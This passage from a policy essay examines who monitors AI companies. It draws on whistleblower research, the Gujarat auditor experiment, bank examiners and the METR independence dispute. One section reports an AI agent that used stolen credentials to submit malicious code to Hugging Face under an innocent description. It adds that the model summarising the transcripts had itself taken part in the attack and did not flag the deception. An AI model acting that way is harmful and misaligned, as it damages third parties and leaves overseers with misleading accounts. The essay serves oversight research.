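Retaliation is common. Of the employee whistleblowers Dyck, Morse and Zingales could identify, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. These were major fraud cases, so the figure may not apply to someone who raises a routine concern with a manager.

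Internal reports can also do good without becoming public. Stubben and Welch studied records from a large provider of internal reporting systems and found that companies whose staff used these systems more went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This does not prove that the reports prevented trouble, because better-run companies may encourage more reports. But it suggests that a high number of internal complaints need not be a bad sign, and that a developer with none has reason to worry.

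### Leaks, mistakes and grudges

The strongest practical objection is that a document showing that a model is dangerous may also show a rival how to build it, or a criminal how to misuse it. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) reply in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that lawmakers can design protections to avoid exposing trade secrets. California does this by protecting reports to officials and keeping those reports out of public records. But the public then depends on the officials to act, and if they ignore a report, the state's SB 53 gives the employee no protected way to tell anyone else.

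Some disclosures will be wrong. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Most experts disagreed, and Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. He had released transcripts of his conversations with the chatbot, so others could judge his evidence. A claim about a secret model is much harder to check, which is one reason to report it to an official who can demand the records.

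An employee may also raise a safety concern to get revenge or to make a deserved dismissal look like retaliation. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment where participants played managers, employees who could report them, and prosecutors. When employees could gain protection just by claiming to believe there was wrongdoing, they made more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Requiring some evidence for protection reduced the problem.

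SB 53 and the federal bill both require the employee to have a reasonable belief, so the employee's word alone is not enough. An official can also check a report against the company's documents, whatever the official thinks of the person who sent it. Financial pressure usually discourages reporting, because employees who own shares in an AI company may lose a lot of money if they damage it.

LawAI argues that a law like the federal bill would cost companies very little, because they would only have to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report serious wrongdoing. That understates the cost of defending against a mistaken claim in court, and California also requires companies to run an internal reporting system. These costs are still small for a company that spends billions on computing. However, much of the published case for stronger protection comes from a few campaigners, and Koch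 co-wrote three of the works above. Their proposals would be easier to assess if AI companies published how many internal safety reports they received and how they responded.

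## Who checks the monitors?

An official may ignore a whistleblower's warning, or an evaluator may leave an unwelcome finding out of a report, and the public might never know. Monitors' employers, careers or friends can tie them to the companies they watch.

### Ways to depend on a company

| What the monitor depends on | How this could soften a report | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A harsh report may cost the monitor its next contract | Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it |
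| Access | The company may not invite the monitor back | METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the Hugging Face attack |
| Permission to publish | The company can remove evidence, or the monitor may leave out what it expects to lose | Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings |
| Future jobs | Staff may avoid offending a possible employer | AI companies want to hire the people that safety institutes need |
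| Friendship | It is unpleasant to accuse a friend and easy to believe one | METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff |

A rule that removes one of these ties can leave the others in place. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it needs their permission for access. OpenAI first planned for the Hugging Face investigators to spend two days on site. They could get more time only if OpenAI agreed, and it invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate.

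GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model used most to read the transcripts, had taken a minor part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI-written summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed the problem and found no evidence that the omission was deliberate.

A monitor with none of these ties may still be unaccountable. If a billionaire paid a private team to test AI models, the team might have no ties to the companies, but only the billionaire could replace it if it was careless or exaggerated its findings. Valencia's ditch-riders, by contrast, were accountable to all the farmers while being independent of any one of them.

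### Gujarat changes who pays the auditor

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a monitor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to be audited every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

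Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other half, which they picked at random, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the report said.
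3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. A reading just under the legal limit is convenient for a plant, because it passes without looking too good to be true. For particles in the air, this is how many readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit:

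| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent.

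Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. Part of this drop is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

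Honest reports probably mattered to the plants because the regulator punished the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants. An honest report on an AI company would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it separately. They also had good reasons to think the changes depended on one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business, even if someone occasionally repeats the measurements.

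The White House accord is more like the old system in Gujarat than the new one. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. Unlike the accord's auditors, those in Gujarat also had to send a copy of their reports to the regulator.

### Two examiners at the same bank

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervision is a useful precedent partly because researchers know something about how it goes wrong.

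Many American banks have two supervisors, one federal and one from their state. Since the 1990s, the two have taken turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and rate each bank's overall soundness. Because the turns follow a fixed schedule, a bank can't arrange for the gentler examiner to come in a bad year. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used these rotations in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013) to compare how the two supervisors treated the same banks.

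Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating nearly twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners were due, so the banks seem to have prepared for the stricter examiners.

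States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. This is a correlation, and the abstract of the 2014 published version claims only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective. One of the four researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a federal supervisor, so the comparison favors his employer.

Two explanations for the states' leniency fitted the data. State examiners had less money and expertise, and they went easier on banks when local unemployment was high. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. But they were explaining the difference between two kinds of examiner, so they could have missed a motive that made both equally lenient.

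The effect of unemployment suggests that public accountability may not be enough. The state examiners worked for a public body and seem to have cared about local people who needed the banks to keep lending, but when a bank failed, much of the cost fell on a national insurance fund. An AI safety institute might be lenient for similar reasons if its own country got most of the jobs and investment from AI while other countries shared the danger.

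### What the New York Fed learned about itself

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of Wall Street's largest banks. In 2009, its president asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, to work with eight senior officials on what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis. In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that they had found a pattern of timidity, in which supervisors deferred to banks too much and were "less aggressive in finding issues or in following up on them".

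Beim distinguishes two kinds of regulatory capture. In the strong form, a regulator gives an industry favours, such as protection from competition. In the weak form, it fails to enforce rules that the industry dislikes. He found much weak capture but no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. New York Fed officials nevertheless asked him to remove the phrase "regulatory capture" from his report, according to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). ICBA represents small banks, which complain about how regulators treat Wall Street.

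Beim thought ambition explained much of the timidity. His impression, from long experience, was that all bright regulators in mid-career hoped for a good job at a company they regulated, and he noted that one of the eight officials had since joined GE Capital. This is in some tension with the finding that such hopes did not explain the leniency of state examiners, although the two concern different regulators.

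He also blamed the regulators' need for the banks' help. Around 1980, when Beim was selling a new kind of financial contract called a swap, New York Fed officials asked him to explain it. After several hours with him, they still had only an elementary understanding. He told the senators that a regulator can demand data but has to talk to the people involved to learn what the data mean. If the regulator is confrontational, he said, those people usually hand over only the facts.

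Embedded AI evaluators face the same difficulty. METR learned a lot from interviews with Anthropic staff, who might have said less if they had expected a hostile report. A monitor without good relationships inside a company might be more independent but understand less of what it saw.

Beim's report was a self-examination without a comparison group, so it can't show whether examiners who work inside a bank become more deferential than those who only visit. The public rarely sees such a report. The New York Fed meant to keep this one confidential, but a commission set up by Congress subpoenaed it and put it online.

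### The dispute over METR

METR is the most prominent independent evaluator of AI companies, so its own independence has attracted close attention. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and unable to do anything that Anthropic does not allow.

Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. They also share a research centre with some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to stand aside from an audit.

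METR's record is somewhat reassuring about these ties. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions, and about how close its models were to a safety threshold. Nobody knows whether reviewers without these ties would have been harsher. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would be fairly cheap and would give readers more information than a general disclosure does.

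Gyges's point about numbers is partly right. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body has ten times as many staff as METR, and reactors change far more slowly than AI models. METR could not keep track of everything at Anthropic, let alone at several companies. But an inspector can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample, as the colleges in Gujarat did.

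The argument about money has two parts. The first is that METR accepts free use of companies' models. METR estimated that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR reported raising in the six months to August 2026. METR could probably afford to pay for its ordinary use of the models, which would remove the objection. But the unusually high volumes it needed at OpenAI depended as much on the company's cooperation as on money.

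The second part concerns donors. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which got its money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof. A donor with shares in Anthropic has much less influence over METR than Anthropic would have as a paying client, but readers still have reason to want the connection disclosed.

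Gyges ranks METR's lack of authority as the least important objection. The Gujarat experiment suggests it matters more than that, because one of the main flaws in the old system was that plants could drop strict auditors. Anthropic can likewise stop inviting METR at any time. A company that dropped METR straight after a critical report would look bad, but it could wait a few months and give another reason.

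Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, and in calling METR complicit for not correcting it. Gyges gives no evidence of malice in the post, and METR had earlier tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw AI companies.

### What METR says about its own limits

The post appeared in September 2026, a month before Anthropic announced new terms. Boero (2026) told French readers in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. That is true of the evaluators' conclusions but not of all their evidence.

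METR has openly acknowledged such limits, writing that its early 2026 assessment of four companies "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It let companies leave quietly and mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report did not mark the removals.

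METR's right to disclose redactions still lets readers know that material is missing and what METR thinks of it, but they have to take METR's word that it does not matter. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March, it had the unredacted original and could judge whether the company's cuts were reasonable. For its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It tried to tell readers where its conclusions relied on this evidence.

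### Can readers judge the evaluators?

Cotra, who works at METR herself, thinks outsiders can do much of the checking if evaluators publish their evidence and methods. If evaluators gave only a verdict, outsiders could not tell a thorough investigation from a poor one. With the evidence and methods, Cotra argues, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She adds that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from speed than company employees do.

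The Hugging Face report supports Cotra's argument. Because the investigators described their methods, readers could see that OpenAI had limited them to a short list of questions and that they had relied on a model involved in the attack. Readers criticised both, but could not rerun the analysis because the report did not include the investigators' code or their instructions to the AI models. Cotra acknowledges this, and accepts that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie outright.

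Her argument is much weaker for METR's heavily redacted assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. The information companies most want to keep secret may also be the most important, so the public will often have the least evidence where a biased evaluator could do the most harm.

Another evaluator with access to the same confidential evidence could fill part of this gap. It could report whether it had reached the same conclusion without publishing the evidence. Readers would then have to trust two organisations instead of one, which helps only if the second has no stake in agreeing with the first.

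### Who are the users?

Under Ostrom's rule, monitors of a commons answer to its users or are users themselves. The word "users" covers both those who draw on the resource and those who suffer when it is overused. A farmer in Valencia was both, taking water from the canal and going short if others took too much. In AI, developers use up the margin of safety, but most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are not developers.

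| Whom the monitor answers to | What they most want it to catch | What they might let pass | How they could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers together | A rival that breaks an agreement | Risks that all of them accept | Replace it or stop paying |
| One national government | Broken laws and threats to the country | Risks from companies the country depends on, and harm abroad | Change its leaders, budget or powers |
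| The exposed public | Serious harm to anyone | Technical failings that attract no attention | Few direct means at present |

American banking has a version of the first arrangement. As the think tank Demos points out, the banks in each region choose most of the directors of their regional Federal Reserve Bank. Demos's conclusion that the financial industry already "owns" the New York Fed overstates the banks' influence, because regional Feds supervise banks on behalf of a federal agency in Washington. But depositors and taxpayers, who pay for many of the banks' failures, have no similar say in choosing the directors.

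A monitor that answers to a government is accountable to more of the people at risk than one that answers to developers. But the state bank examiners show how that accountability can fail when those people also profit from the risk.

The people exposed to AI risks live in every country and can't hire or dismiss anyone directly. Legislators can question a monitor on their behalf, courts can award damages, and a monitor's governing board can include people with no connection to the industry. But none of these safeguards represents a farmer in Kenya, who could lose as much from an AI catastrophe as anyone in California. Publication is the only safeguard that reaches everyone, which is another reason to limit redactions.

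If Ostrom's rule is meant to make monitors answer to those who lose when the resource runs out, the users here are mainly the public. Developers should still be able to challenge a monitor that gets facts wrong or leaks their secrets. They can do that without choosing the monitor, setting its fee or deciding when it leaves.

### Taking the choice away from the company

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic wanted pooled or government funding for evaluators, but said it would pay Accenture directly because neither yet existed. This arrangement fits poorly with Anthropic's view that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team that does the work may still depend on Anthropic's fees. Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet they mattered a great deal to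 the office that audited Enron.

A compulsory levy on frontier developers would be more reliable than a voluntary pool, because no company could withhold its share after a bad report. The public board that inspects American auditors gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture, so developers could afford a levy.

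Pooling the money does little if each company still picks its evaluator. In Gujarat the researchers assigned the auditors, and a public agency could do the same for AI. Random assignment would be harder for AI because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, whereas more than 40 audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. Companies would soon know all the evaluators well. They could also raise valid objections, for instance that an evaluator already worked for a competitor. The agency could consider such objections, but require them in writing and publish how many it accepted.

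### Rotation and repeat checks

Regular rotation would stop evaluators from growing too attached to one company, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Gujarat already made plants change audit firms every three years, and false reports were still common because each new firm also needed to please its clients. Bank supervision became more lenient when federal and state examiners began to alternate instead of examining banks together. AI evaluators also need time to learn how a company works, so frequent rotation would waste some of their expertise.

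Two evaluators with overlapping terms would keep more of that expertise, because one could stay while the other was replaced. The new evaluator might also notice problems that the remaining one had come to accept.

Repeat checks are better supported by evidence, but they would have to be more frequent in AI. If 20 per cent of audits were independently selected for a repeat visit, an auditor who falsified results at ten plants in Gujarat would have about an 89 per cent chance of being checked at least once. At the same rate, an evaluator that softened a single report on an AI company would have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a check. Only a few major reports are published each year, so someone could check all of them, starting with the claims that rest on redacted evidence.

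A second laboratory can repeat a smoke measurement more easily than a second evaluator can repeat a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. The bank examiners disagreed most about management, which they could not simply measure. Two honest AI evaluators might differ just as much, so a disagreement would be a reason to examine their arguments but would not prove that one was biased.

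The prospect of a future job at an inspected company needs a separate remedy. Beim wanted Congress to bar regulators for three years from working in the industry they had regulated, in place of narrower one-year limits. A ban that long could make it very hard to recruit AI evaluators, because most of their skills are useful mainly to AI companies. Another approach, which would be easy to apply to a team of six, is to recheck the work of people who leave for a company they inspected. Mondaq's *GAO Recommends Enhancements to FDIC Risk Supervision* reports that the agency insuring US bank deposits lacked a process for deciding when to do this for its departing examiners.

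### Duties to publish

Evaluators and companies could reveal much more about their arrangements without exposing technical secrets. A law could require them to publish who pays, what access the company refused, how many passages it removed and why, and when an engagement ends. American listed companies must already announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. The same rule for AI evaluations would have required any company that left METR's four-company assessment to announce it.

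Redactions could also expire. Details that would help a competitor today may be of little use once several newer models have replaced the one they describe. A rule could require companies to release them after, say, 18 months, unless an outside body agreed they were still dangerous. That would be too late to affect decisions about that model, but evaluators would write their reports knowing that other people would eventually see the evidence.
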